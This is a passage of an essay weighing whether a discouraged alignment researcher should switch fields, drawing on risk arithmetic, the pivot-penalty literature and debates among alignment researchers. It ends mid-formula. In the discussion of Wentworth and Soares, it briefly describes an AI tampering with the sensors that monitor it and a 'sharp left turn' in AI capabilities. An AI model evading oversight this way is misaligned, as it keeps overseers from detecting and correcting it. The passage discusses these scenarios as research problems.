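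*A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* applies this reasoning to careers. With AI risk at 90% and biorisk at 10%, a person would have to be able to cut biorisk by more than nine times as many points as AI risk for biosecurity to be the better choice. The post also shows that uncertainty about the risks changes little if they are independent, because one can use the average estimate for each. A researcher who thinks AI risk is equally likely to be 25% or 95% can use 60%, at which cutting biorisk by one point lowers total risk by 0.40 points.

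People tend to miss this interaction. In an experiment by Adam Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths, participants divided a fixed budget among several independent existential risks. On average they spread it too evenly, giving too little to the risks that people were least likely to survive. If the chances of surviving two risks are 4% and 40%, for example, raising the first to 9% is better than raising the second to 80%, because the chance of surviving both is then 3.6% rather than 3.2%. A commenter on the study objected that real risks are much smaller, and Elga agreed that the effect is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%. If the chances are 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the first is worth only 10% more than the same improvement to the second. The interaction therefore probably matters to someone who has given up on alignment, though someone who puts AI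 risk at 5% can ignore it.

The interaction also raises alignment's advantage over pandemic prevention, from 125-fold to about 160-fold if AI risk is 25%. If AI risk is 95%, the advantage is about 9,300-fold, partly because there is more AI risk to remove. In that case, even a researcher who was 99% sure that alignment had no plan of attack would expect to do over ninety times as much good in alignment as in biosecurity. I would not take such an extreme result literally. 80,000 Hours also distrusts such large ratios, since unpredictable events can make work on a less pressing problem useful. But the result shows that pessimism about AI is a poor argument for moving to an unrelated risk.

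Pessimism doesn't weaken the case for AI policy in the same way, because policy lowers a itself. The last column of the table stays at 0.98 points however high AI risk is. For someone who puts a at 95%, policy work that cuts AI risk by a twentieth of a point does about as much for survival as biosecurity work that cuts pandemic risk by a whole point. Policy can still be a bad choice if the pessimist also thinks that no government or company will accept limits on AI, but failing at alignment research is not evidence for that.

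Some people who have discussed this choice hold such views. *If you are too stressed, walk away from the front lines*, a LessWrong post, warns readers against rushing into alignment research out of fear. The post still holds that alignment researchers will save the world, and suggests that others recruit them, raise money for them, talk to politicians, look after their mental health or cook them pasta. A footnote says that AGI accounts for almost all existential risk, so people should judge other problems by their relevance to alignment. Climate change, for instance, would deserve attention in proportion to how much it hampered alignment research.

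A commenter replies that the people who save the world may instead be those who get the leading AI companies to stop, or who bring about a global moratorium on AGI. The commenter thinks there is no time to solve alignment without such measures, and that solving it may be impossible anyway. The two disagree about whether research or policy matters more, but neither suggests working on an unrelated risk.

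The footnote gives a weaker reason for this than the two-risk calculation does. Suppose AI risk were 10% and all other risks together were 0.1%. AGI would then account for almost all existential risk, but cutting another risk by a given amount would keep 90% of its value, because AI would probably not kill the people saved. Other fields would offer little only because there was little other risk to remove.

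### Reasons to work on another risk anyway

*Longtermists Should Work on AI* (simeon_c and Amber Dawn, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that nearly everyone who thinks most moral value lies in the far future should work on AI, including most of those trained in biology. It also argued that they should try to stop AGI if alignment turned out to be impossible. In August 2022, Tom Shlomi replied there that people have to survive until AGI to benefit from it, so someone very well suited to preventing nuclear war might reduce existential risk more by doing that than by working on AI.

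Shlomi is right that another catastrophe could come first, and the two-risk formula already allows for this, since people survive both risks with probability (1 − a)(1 − b) whether the pandemic comes before or after AGI. The order matters more for the size of b, because if an aligned AGI would prevent later pandemics, only the pandemic risk before AGI counts. A 2% risk spread evenly over a century comes to 0.2% in the ten years before AGI, and removing that 0.2% would add 0.15 percentage points to the chance of survival when AI risk is 25%. simeon_c expects most of this century's extinction risk from pathogens to come after 2050, which would make the risk before AGI even smaller, though an AI that helped people design pathogens could make that risk arrive earlier.

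Shlomi's second objection is stronger. A catastrophe that leaves most people alive could still change whether, when and how they build AGI, in which case the risks would not be independent. *Compound existential risk*, a reference entry on combinations of risks, gives the example of climate change raising international tensions and so triggering an AI race. Suppose a nuclear war that people survived would raise the later risk from AI from 25% to 35%. Cutting the chance of that war by one point would then add 0.10 points to the chance of long-term survival. That is much less than the 0.75 points for preventing human extinction, but such wars are probably much likelier than extinction, so there is more risk to remove. Cutting their chance from 20% to 10% would add one point.

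This gives a moderate pessimist a good reason to consider other fields, but gives an extreme pessimist little reason to. If AI risk is already 95%, a war could raise it by at most 5 percentage points, so each point cut from the probability of war would lower AI risk by at most 0.05 points. A war might even lower AI risk if it destroyed chip factories and delayed AGI by decades, though it would still be worth preventing because of the people it would kill.

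People alive today matter even if humanity doesn't survive in the long run, and counting only the chance of long-term survival leaves them out. Suppose AI risk is 95%, AGI is ten years away, and a pandemic that killed everyone would strike in about five. The world's eight billion people have forty years left to live on average. Cutting the pandemic risk by one percentage point saves 80 million of them in expectation. AI would kill about 76 million of those five years later, and the other four million would live another 35 years, for a total of some 520 million years of life. Cutting AI risk by one point saves about 78 million people for thirty years each, or 2.4 billion years. AI policy still does about 4.5 times as much good per point, compared with twenty times when only long-term survival counts. A researcher who could cut pandemic risk by five times as many points as AI risk should then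 move to biosecurity, even with AI risk this high.

Some economic theory supports giving more weight to nearer benefits when extinction looks likely. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds, in an economic model, that extinction risk makes people more impatient. In the model, having children can at least partly offset the risk of one's own death, but not the risk that everyone dies. The paper concludes that people have less incentive to invest in avoiding extinction as the threat grows. A pessimist who turns to shorter-term work may be responding reasonably to an uncertain future, but if everyone did the same, nobody would be trying to make it less uncertain.

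The philosopher David Thorstad reaches a related conclusion in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He argues that the higher people think existential risk is, the less they should value reducing it, because those who survive one catastrophe may soon die in another. If the risk stayed at 20% a century, humanity could expect to survive only four more centuries, compared with 99 if it stayed at 1%. He says the best way to avoid this conclusion is to assume that risk is high now but will soon become very low, an assumption he considers questionable. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that even if his argument made reducing existential risk a hundred times less valuable, the value would still be enormous because so many people could live in the future.

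Thorstad's argument reduces the value of surviving AGI and of surviving a pandemic by the same factor, so it doesn't favour working on one over the other to protect the distant future. It does make the years gained by people alive today a larger share of the total value. Someone who expects an aligned AGI to prevent most later catastrophes can reject his conclusion, but that expectation is also a further reason to work on AI.

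## What it costs a researcher to change field

A researcher who changes field leaves behind knowledge, contacts and a reputation that took years to build, and at first she may do much worse than people already in the new field. The comparison of fields left this out because it treated workers as interchangeable. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured this disadvantage across science as a whole in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*. For each of 25.8 million papers and 1.72 million US patents, they measured how far it had moved from its authors' earlier work and how often later work cited it.

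### How far people move and how their work does

For papers, the measure uses the journals in the reference list. Hill and colleagues count how often a new paper cites each journal, do the same for everything its author published in the previous three years, and treat the two sets of counts as vectors. Then:

pivot size = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two vectors

The pivot is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals as the author's earlier papers in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of them. If the earlier papers cited journals A and B equally often, and the new one cites A and C equally often, the cosine and the pivot are both 0.5.

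Three papers from 2020 illustrate the scale. A researcher who had studied the MERS coronavirus in camels scored 0.18 for a paper on isolating the virus that causes COVID-19. Another, who had worked on HIV and influenza vaccines, scored 0.51 for a paper on a COVID vaccine. A third, who had modelled urban crime, scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the epidemic.

Papers tend to be cited less the further they move, or "pivot", from a researcher's earlier work. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields* reports that 7.4% of the papers with the smallest pivots were in the top 5% by citations for their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. Average citations were about 30% above the norm for the field and year for the smallest pivots, and about 55% below it for the largest. Large pivots are also harder to publish. Nearly all the preprints with the smallest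 pivots appeared in a journal within five years, but only two thirds of those with the largest did. The pattern holds in 93.5% of fields, and it has grown stronger over five decades.

Some of this gap exists because people who move a long way differ from people who don't, so Hill and colleagues also compared papers by the same person. In a sample from 2005 to 2010, going from a pivot of 0 to 1 lowered the hit rate by 7.5 percentage points across all authors, but by only 4.1 points between papers by the same author. The drop was still 3.1 points between papers by the same author in the same journal, so it is only partly explained by unfamiliar journals being reluctant to publish newcomers.

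The study's most alarming estimate is that switching to a new field lowers the chance of a hit by about 40%. A switch typically raises the pivot from about 0.5 to 0.7, which across all authors is associated with a fall of about two percentage points in the hit rate. But the researcher from the start of this report is six years into her work. For authors four to nine years into their careers, comparing each person's own papers gives an estimated fall of 3.7 points for a full pivot. At that rate, raising the pivot by 0.2 would lower the hit rate by about 0.7 points, from 7.0% to 6.2%, or roughly a tenth.

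The smaller estimate also has a weakness, because it compares papers that one person published in the same year. Many of the papers far from that person's usual field must be side projects, which may do badly because they get less attention. That would exaggerate the loss from moving. But the person also keeps their old collaborators and reputation, which would hide some of the loss. A loss of between a tenth and two fifths seems a reasonable working range for someone who changes field completely.

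### When the old work fails

People might change field because they have run out of ideas, in which case their later papers would have done badly anyway. To account for this, Hill and colleagues looked at two kinds of event that researchers didn't choose.

The first is the retraction of a paper that other researchers had built on. The study covers 13,455 retracted papers and about 165,000 researchers who had cited one before its retraction, excluding the retracted papers' own authors. It compares these researchers, before and after the retraction, with matched researchers who had cited different papers from the same journal and year. Relative to the matched group, the affected researchers' pivot size rose by 0.025 and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Among those who had cited the retracted paper more than once, and so presumably depended on it more, pivot size rose by 0.037 and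 the hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points.

If moving caused all of that fall, a full pivot would lower the chance of a hit by about 16 percentage points, four times the figure for ordinary papers by the same person. Distance probably doesn't explain all of it. A retraction can also make the surrounding subject less attractive to everyone else. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, studied over 1,100 cases and found that earlier papers on related topics had a lasting 5 to 10% drop in citations. Researchers who stayed close to the retracted work would therefore have lost readers too.

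A smaller test in psychology also suggests that failure harms researchers in addition to any harm from the move. In 2015, a large project tried to reproduce 100 findings published in 2008, and 64 failed. Hill and colleagues followed 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited the failed findings. Their pivot size rose by only 0.014, but their hit rate fell by 0.015. If distance explained the whole fall, a full pivot would lower the chance of a hit by 112 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, but it gives no reason to think these researchers would have been fine if they had not moved.

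COVID-19 drew researchers towards a new subject instead of driving them from an old one. Papers from 2020 had had little time to collect citations, so Hill and colleagues scored them by how often past papers in the same journal had become hits. COVID papers scored clearly higher than other papers, but their scores fell the further their authors had moved from their earlier work. For researchers from distant fields, this penalty offset much of the advantage of writing about COVID. Larger teams and new co-authors were associated with higher scores, but the penalty remained. It appeared in about 60% of fields for COVID papers, compared with about 90% for other papers that year. Small samples may explain some of the difference, but a penalty for inexperience should also be weaker where nobody has much experience.

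An alignment researcher whose approach fails is more like a scientist who relied on a retracted paper than one who turned to COVID. She loses part of what she knew, as did the scientists who relied on the paper. Those who turned to COVID could have continued their earlier work, which was worth as much as before. The analogy is loose because a retraction is public, while she has only her own judgement that the approach has failed. Most of the scientists affected by retractions also moved very little, since a move of 0.025 is about an eighth of a typical change of field.

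A more basic problem with applying the retraction result to her is that it compares people who built on work that failed with people who built on work that held up, and she can no longer join the second group. She needs to know how people who leave a declining approach do compared with people who stay.

Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 machine-learning scientists after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet did so well at recognising images that the field began to abandon its older statistical methods. Scientists who kept to their old topics published more papers, but from 2013 their work had less impact than that of colleagues who moved. Scientists who moved further from their earlier work had more impact, though most moved only moderately. Those who had been most successful adapted more slowly.

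The two results are compatible because the machine-learning scientists moved in the same direction as their field. They kept their colleagues, their conferences and most of their mathematics, and the audience for the new work was growing. A theorist who starts running experiments on language models is in a similar position. If she moves to pandemic prevention instead, the larger study is the better guide. Bao and colleagues also cite earlier findings that changing topics frequently lowers productivity early in a career but raises it later, and that modest shifts help postdoctoral researchers find faculty jobs.

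### Citations and the value of moving

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, had one evaluator assess the preprint of the pivot study. Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that the evaluator praised the data but thought the study should have explored the benefits of pivoting further. The evaluator also suspected that rewards for a move might come late, that journals' preferences might have changed, and that fields would be a better measure of distance than journals. In the published supplement, which answers some of these concerns, Hill and colleagues find a similar penalty whether they count citations over two, five or ten years, and the penalty persists when they measure distance by field. They have no equally direct answer about benefits, because a researcher's move can benefit the world even if her own papers do worse.

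Citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, and a much-cited alignment paper may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. A memo that persuades a government to require safety tests may have no citations. The journal measure also works poorly for computer science, because the database treats each year's conference proceedings as a new journal. An author who publishes at the same conference in two different years can therefore appear to have changed field. Much alignment theory appears on internet forums and never enters the database.

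Alignment researchers probably lose less by changing field because alignment is young. A specialist in a mature science gives up methods that took generations to develop, whereas much of what an alignment theorist knows consists of ideas that haven't worked. That knowledge saves her and her colleagues from trying the same ideas again, but she would waste less by leaving than the specialist would. AI policy is also young, so fewer of her colleagues there would have a twenty-year head start.

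Even if a researcher's productivity falls when she changes field, the new field may be important enough to make up for it. If moving reduces her productivity by 40%, an average year's work in the new field has to be worth at least 1.7 times as much as a year in the old one. If it reduces her productivity by 10%, 1.1 times is enough. Even the extreme drop from 7.4% to 2.2% would require a ratio of only about 3.4. In the invented example where a place in alignment was worth 125 times as much as one in pandemic prevention, no plausible loss of productivity would change the answer. But such a loss could easily decide between alignment research and AI policy if she thinks they are about equally valuable.

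How much a researcher loses by changing field also depends on how long she has to recover. Dashun Wang, who co-wrote the study, told Physics World that changing direction is costly "at least initially". Suppose she works at half her normal productivity for three years after a move and normally after that. If AGI is ten years away, she loses 15% of her remaining output. If it is two years away, she loses half. The people who expect AGI soonest, who often feel the strongest pull towards work with faster results, therefore have the least time to become good at it.

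### What it takes to get someone to move

Scientists seem to consider these costs large. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers studied how they respond to funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which sometimes reserves money for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. In LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), he says these grants typically offer $2 million to $3 million. He compared the wording of each call for applications with the applicants' earlier abstracts to see how far they would have to move from their previous work, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation*.

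Myers concluded that even a small change of direction takes a substantial amount of money. According to the abstract of his working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to move by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies ordinary funding of about $330,000 a year. The abstract of the published article gives no dollar figure, so the $1 million is best taken as a rough indication.

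This estimate is the amount of research funding, not salary, needed to move a researcher who would otherwise stay in their field. A discouraged alignment researcher may be willing to switch without it. The estimate matters more to a foundation that wants to turn theorists into policy researchers, because the foundation may do better to hire people whose work is already close to policy. However, Myers adds that targeted grants may more than repay their extra cost because they attract more productive scientists.

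Some moves also require a new qualification. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examines applicants to doctoral programmes, 15% of whom got in. Applicants who had moved an average distance from their earlier subject were 0.8 percentage points less likely to get in, a relative fall of about 5%. The penalty per unit of distance was 74% smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone in the new field. That difference wasn't statistically significant on the study's main measure of distance, though it was on two alternatives. An alignment theorist who wants a doctorate in biology could reasonably spend her first few months working with a biologist who might recommend her.

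### Personal fit

All these figures are averages, and a particular researcher may lose much more or much less. To judge her personal fit, she has to distinguish absolute from comparative advantage. An absolute advantage means doing a job better than someone else. A comparative advantage means giving up less than someone else would in order to do it, and a person can have it in a job that isn't her best. Suppose a theorist and her colleague could each take either of two jobs, and that these numbers describe how much good they would do in a year:

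| | Alignment theory | AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| The theorist | 10 | 8 |
| Her colleague | 6 | 2 |

The theorist is better than her colleague at both jobs, and she achieves more in alignment than in policy. But if she does alignment and her colleague does policy, they achieve 12 units between them, and if they swap, they achieve 14. This is because she gives up only 2 units by doing policy instead of alignment, while her colleague would give up 4.

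Whether the theorist should take the policy job depends on what other people would do. If her colleague will work on alignment anyway and the policy job would otherwise stay empty, she adds 10 by joining him and 8 by taking the job, so she should stay. If an experienced official who would achieve 9 also wants the job, she would make things worse by taking it, because she would achieve only 8. She therefore has to ask the employer who else applied and ask her present colleagues whether anyone could take over her work, which is fairly easy in a field of fifty people.

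Her numbers in the second column depend on which of her skills transfer. Bao and colleagues note that scientists who adapt successfully often apply a method they already know to a new subject. The researcher who moved from crime to COVID, for example, had already written a paper on events that make further events more likely. One burglary may lead to others nearby, and infections behave similarly. His pivot score of 0.95 therefore overstates how much he had to learn.

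Alignment theorists spend much of their time looking for ways a plausible safety proposal could fail. That skill is useful in policy, where officials have to decide whether a company's test shows what the company claims. Game theory helps in designing limits that rival countries would keep to. But theorists usually don't know how a legislature works, whom to approach, or how to write a two-page brief that a busy official will act on. For similar reasons, MIRI needed different staff and skills when it turned towards policy and public communication.

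The skills gap is easier to close in engineering. A theorist usually knows the mathematics behind machine learning but may never have run a large experiment. She can learn quickly because faulty code tends to fail within minutes. AI systems can now write much of the code, so her advantage would be in deciding what to test.

An alignment researcher's skills carry over least to laboratory biology. Probability and computer modelling are useful for forecasting epidemics and analysing genetic data, but experimental technique takes years of supervised practice. Parts of biosecurity are more open to generalists, and someone from alignment would probably do better to start there than in a laboratory.

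A researcher can test whether she would suit a new field before resigning. She might write a policy memo in a week and ask an official what was wrong with it, reproduce a published experiment in a month, or spend a summer on a project with someone in the field. Suppose she has ten years left to work and does 1.2 units of good a year in alignment. She thinks there is a 40% chance that she would suit policy and do 3 units a year, and a 60% chance that she wouldn't and would do 0.5. Over the ten years, she would do 15 units on average if she moved at once and 12 if she stayed. If she first took a three-month test that reliably showed whether she suits policy, and moved only if she did, she would average 18.7 units. If the test were right only 80% of the time, she would still average 16.5.

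If she has two years left instead of ten, moving at once is worth 3 units, slightly more than taking the less reliable test first, because the test's three months would be an eighth of her time. If her employer would take her back after a year, the move itself is also a test, though it takes longer.

A short trial in a new field tends to underrate a researcher, since nearly everybody does badly at first. She should compare herself with other newcomers and give more weight to how fast she improves than to the quality of her first memo. Wang advises people who change field to base their new work on the conventions of either the old field or the new one. His data support this only weakly, because the penalty for changing field was almost as large among papers that were about equally conventional. He also suggests that institutions give newcomers protected time and pair them with established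 scholars, which would at least make a trial more informative.

Motivation affects productivity in both fields. If six years of failure have cut a researcher's output in alignment to 60% of what it was, a move that restores her energy but otherwise lowers her productivity by 40% would leave her output where it is now. She should first find out whether she has lost interest in alignment or is only tired. If two months off bring her interest back, she needed a rest. If she spends them reading about trade treaties and inspection regimes unprompted, that is better evidence for moving than her discouragement was.

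## The case for staying with the core problem

A researcher may have good reason to stay with the core problem even if other work would suit her and she would lose little by switching. She might be calling the problem hopeless because she finds it unpleasant to think about. If no quick solution exists, slow work could be worth doing even though AGI will probably arrive before anyone finishes it. Even if most alignment researchers should leave, some should stay, and she could be one of them.

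### Why researchers drift toward easy problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment theorist John Wentworth accuses most of his colleagues of leaving the core problem without admitting it. He attributes this to the streetlight effect, named after a joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

Wentworth mainly blames selection for researchers' focus on easy problems. He imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check. Bob works on debate, a method in which AIs argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right. Alice learns enough about ELK to see that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob has small but tangible results, so he carries on and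 funders keep paying him. When this happens across a whole field, most of the people left are working on whatever is easiest.

The effect can be large. Suppose a hundred newcomers divide evenly between hard and easy problems, and that each year 60% of those on hard problems leave, compared with 10% of those on easy ones. After three years, about three people are still working on hard problems and 36 on easy ones. This can happen without anyone deceiving themselves. Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could still be the right ones to work on, since selection would favour them either way. But the selection effect makes a topic's popularity among experienced researchers poor evidence of its importance.

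He thinks AI companies select in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI also needs a safety strategy. If one respected thinker says racing is incompatible with safety and another's views leave some room for racing, the executive will adopt the second thinker's views, probably in a distorted form. A researcher who joins such a company should therefore not be too reassured when its leaders agree with her.

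Selection doesn't explain why newcomers so often choose easy problems in the first place, so Wentworth adds another explanation, which he calls "flinching away". Carol, another imaginary researcher, is studying ELK when she notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. People would then miss the failure, so they couldn't correct it or train the AI to avoid it. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors. When she finds nowhere to start within a few seconds, she goes back to something easier. She may justify this afterward by saying that the problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, that partial progress helps, or that near-term AI will solve the rest. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she doesn't think about the choice, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

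This accusation is almost impossible to answer. Wentworth says that someone who loses one excuse will promptly find another, but a researcher with several good reasons for working on an easier problem would also turn to another reason when one was rejected. He doesn't try to show that existing research misses the hard part, but refers readers to other posts for that, including one by Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares.

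Soares expects an AI's abilities to improve abruptly at some point and extend to many new domains, while its good behaviour fails to extend with them. He calls this the "sharp left turn", and asks how each research plan would keep an AI aimed at its goal through the change. One plan for ELK trains a second AI to report what the first one knows. Soares objects that the first might suddenly develop concepts the second can't follow. He compares this to scanning animals' brains throughout evolution, when the scans might make sense until one species invented language and abstract mathematics. He thinks another plan, to divide AI into narrow services, tries to avoid the problem. He supports interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, but thinks its current aims are too modest.

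Soares admits that he has probably misunderstood some of these plans. His objections also depend heavily on the sharp left turn happening. If AI instead improves gradually, and mostly through training that people control, the second AI has a better chance of keeping up with the first. A researcher who expects gradual improvement of this kind can work on ELK or interpretability without deceiving herself.

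Many commenters on *The Field of AI Alignment* defend incremental work. One compares Wentworth to critics who said neural networks only imitated the surface of language and so were no progress toward intelligence, a claim that became harder to maintain as the networks improved. Wentworth replies that his complaint is that the most popular alignment research is bad, not that most of it is, which could be true of any field. The commenter answers that AI research had the same fault, since many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and almost nobody noticed an important paper on how performance improves with scale.

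In the same exchange, Wentworth says interpretability might plausibly be on track to handle the core problem if people had about ten times as long as they seem to have. On interpretability, at least, he and his critics disagree mainly about how fast the work is progressing.

Another commenter thinks Wentworth is far too confident about ELK and debate. The known objections show that the methods could fail in the worst case, but a patchwork of methods might still work well enough. Researchers who give up at the first difficulty may never find out. A third points out that theorists working directly on the core problem have no reliable sign that they are making useful progress, so they may end up with elegant mathematics that never helps.

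Some researchers deny that their colleagues are rationalising. They say the people they know are intelligent and care about the outcome, so if their work obviously couldn't help, they would want to know and would probably have noticed. These colleagues also earn respect by pointing out new difficulties, so they have a reason not to ignore them. This is a good defence against the charge that their work is obviously useless. It is weaker when the work's usefulness is unclear, as it is for most alignment research, because people can then believe what suits them without ignoring anything obvious.

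Wentworth offers a better test in the comments, because it doesn't require guessing at anyone's motives. He asks whether a result is general enough to stay relevant after people have solved the rest of the problem, since solving it will change several other things in unpredictable ways. A researcher can ask this about an easier project before she starts it.

None of this is a strong argument against moving to policy. In Wentworth's story, Alice is right that she is getting nowhere, and he doesn't accuse her of choosing easy problems over the ones that matter. Some of his critics think her move to technical governance is a good outcome, and that Bob's incremental progress is useful too, at least if the risk from AI is moderate.

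Wentworth's remedy is to recruit different people. He says that student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have supplied most newcomers, and that typical science and engineering undergraduates don't know enough to find a way into the core problem. He wants people with roughly the technical skill of someone with a physics doctorate, and thinks nothing can replace years of study. He would also like them to form a largely separate community so that they don't absorb the present field's priorities. His model is ILIAD, a theory conference where many attendees seemed to have ways into the problem. A later reviewer of the post says that Wentworth is wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible attention to tractability.

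Wentworth says in the comments that he values physicists mostly for how much applied mathematics they know. People usually find an approach to the core problem by noticing that it resembles something they have studied, then using the tools that worked there. He thinks self-study can be enough for people who stay motivated. If our researcher knows little mathematics outside her specialty, six months of learning more might be a better use of her time than a seventh year of the same attempts or a new career.

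Another commenter thinks willingness to remain confused matters more, and observes that Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions. Six years of failure is not unusually long by that standard. But we remember Darwin and Einstein because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the people who stayed confused for ten years and died without finding an answer.

### Leaving openly

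Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as tsvibt, spent about a decade on the core problem. In November 2025 he published advice for people who want to attempt it, although he thinks human intelligence amplification is a better investment. He warns that the most important problems are hard to explain to outsiders, so people working on them can expect less funding, mentorship and influence, and fewer collaborators. He advises them to avoid unnecessary sacrifices and always keep a way out, and he thinks it is fine to decide that this is too much to give up.

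He objects to people "taking an adjacent-adjacent job" and then convincing themselves that it addresses the hard parts. He considers this unhealthy for them, and it misleads others about who is working on what.

In the earlier example, fifty people worked on the core problem with ten years left and together had a 26% chance of solving it. If thirty of them were really doing something easier, the chance would be 16%, and one more departure would lower that chance by 0.49 percentage points instead of 0.24. One of the remaining twenty who trusted the job titles would therefore underestimate the value of staying by half.

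Benson-Tilsen also has advice for those who stay about how to learn from failure. He says they should invent a complete proposal for safe AGI, then look for the fundamental reason it can't work, and do this five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. He recommends complete proposals because someone who works only on components can miss how a plan merely shifts the difficulty from one part to another. When a proposal fails, they should generalise boldly, for example by claiming that no proposal can work unless it has some particular feature, and then try to refute the claim. Our researcher's later ideas turned out to be her early ones restated, so she may be well placed to make such a claim. If her colleagues tried and failed to refute it, they would have gained something from her six years whether or not she stayed.

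### Problems that decision-makers cannot see

In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai gives another reason to be wary of easier problems. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and government officials understand it well enough that they probably won't release an AI, or allow its release, until it is solved. They are likely to overlook an illegible problem. Solving a legible problem can therefore do harm, because it brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

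Suppose that problems A and B could each cause a catastrophe. Leaders understand A and will wait until it is solved. They don't understand B, and each extra year of research has a 5% chance of solving it. If a researcher solves A a year early, leaders stop waiting a year sooner, and that 5% chance is lost. If she instead convinces leaders that B is real, they will wait for a solution to B as well, which is why Dai considers this almost as good as solving B.

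The example assumes that leaders wait. If competition would make them release the AI on the same date whether or not A is solved, solving A removes one of the two dangers with no loss of time. Dai's argument is therefore stronger for cautious companies than for reckless ones.

Dai expects Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to object that people may have to solve some legible problems first, because aligning today's models could teach researchers what they need to align much more capable ones. Dai doubts that current approaches to aligning those later models are promising enough to justify this, and suggests looking for still less legible problems. One commenter says that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, and gives the example of training models on human ratings, which can hide a problem without solving it.

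Another commenter on Dai's post thinks many safety researchers already reason like this. In a 2023 talk, Buck Shlegeris imagined a company about to build an AI powerful enough to transform society, and asked what research he could do now to improve its alignment plan. By that standard, the useful problems are those that companies neglect now but will care about later.

Dai's argument is a reason to keep paying attention to the core problem, but our researcher may be able to do that in another job, since someone also has to explain illegible problems to officials. Explaining them may be very difficult. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai lists issues such as the difficulty of winning an AI race while taking existential risk seriously, and the need for AI to be good at philosophy before people rely on it for safety research. He admits he feels somewhat hopeless about making all of them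 clear to the right people.

### Betting that there is more time

Pessimists about near-term research sometimes conclude that they should do long-term work instead. They argue that AI will probably cause an existential catastrophe soon, and that no near-term approach can make this less likely. If both claims are true, only long-term work has any value. That work will probably be cut short, but a small chance of success is better than none. Long-term work includes recruiting researchers and building institutions as well as developing theory, so our researcher could act on the argument by teaching.

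Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI takes long enough to arrive for a thirty-year research programme to finish, and that the programme would then have a 5% chance of solving alignment. Its overall chance of success is 0.5%, which is better than zero but worse than a near-term approach with even a 1% chance. The case for staying therefore depends on near-term approaches having almost no chance of success, and it is hard to be that sure, because people have tried few of them seriously.

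The argument fails even if no technical approach can work soon, because governments might still agree to stop AGI. If a campaign for such an agreement had a 1% chance of preventing the catastrophe, it would be twice as good as the research programme. To defend the argument, a pessimist would have to show that policy can't help either.

Policy work also improves the odds of the long bet, whose chance of success is:

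chance of success = chance of enough time × chance that research succeeds given enough time

The chance that alignment research succeeds is the chance of having enough time multiplied by the chance that the research would succeed given that time. Someone drawn to this research despite the long odds often thinks that alignment is soluble and time is the main obstacle. Suppose they put the chance of enough time at 10% and the chance that research would then succeed at 40%. Raising the first by one percentage point adds 0.40 points to the overall chance of success, while raising the second by one point adds only 0.10. They should therefore prefer policy work to gain time, unless they can raise the second chance more than four times as easily as the first.

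The preference would reverse if so many people moved to policy that research's chance of success fell below 10%. How many people should do each kind of work therefore depends on how many already do it.

### Why some should stay when most should leave

Philosophers of science have used mathematical models to study this kind of choice. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher argues that a scientific community can do better if some of its members pursue the less promising idea. By the 1790s, only a handful of chemists were still trying to revive the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Joseph Priestley probably defended it for longer than was reasonable, but Kitcher thinks it was good for chemistry that somebody gave the theory every chance. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be large enough to move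 continents, but a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift. Scientists eventually accepted that continents move and never returned to phlogiston, but nobody could have been certain of either result in advance.

Kitcher imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so everyone uses them. But only model-building would have succeeded, so the chemists never find the structure.

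In the simplest version of his model, n people working on a method have this chance of success:

chance of success = p(1 − e^(−kn))

The number p is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited workers, and k describes how quickly extra workers raise its actual chance toward p. Each extra worker adds less than the one before. Kitcher also assumes that at most one method can work, so the community's overall chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances.

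Suppose forty alignment researchers can work on either the core problem or adjacent risks. The chance that they prevent a catastrophe is 0.10(1 − e^(−n/10)) for n people on the core problem and 0.30(1 − e^(−n/10)) for n people on adjacent risks. With the same number of people, adjacent work is three times as likely to prevent a catastrophe.

| People on the core problem | People on adjacent work | Chance from the core problem | Chance from adjacent work | Total |
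|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 0.295 | 0.295 |
| 5 | 35 | 0.039 | 0.291 | 0.330 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.063 | 0.285 | 0.348 |
| 15 | 25 | 0.078 | 0.275 | 0.353 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.086 | 0.259 | 0.346 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.098 | 0 | 0.098 |

The total is highest when one more person would add the same amount to either kind of work. For N people in all, this happens at:

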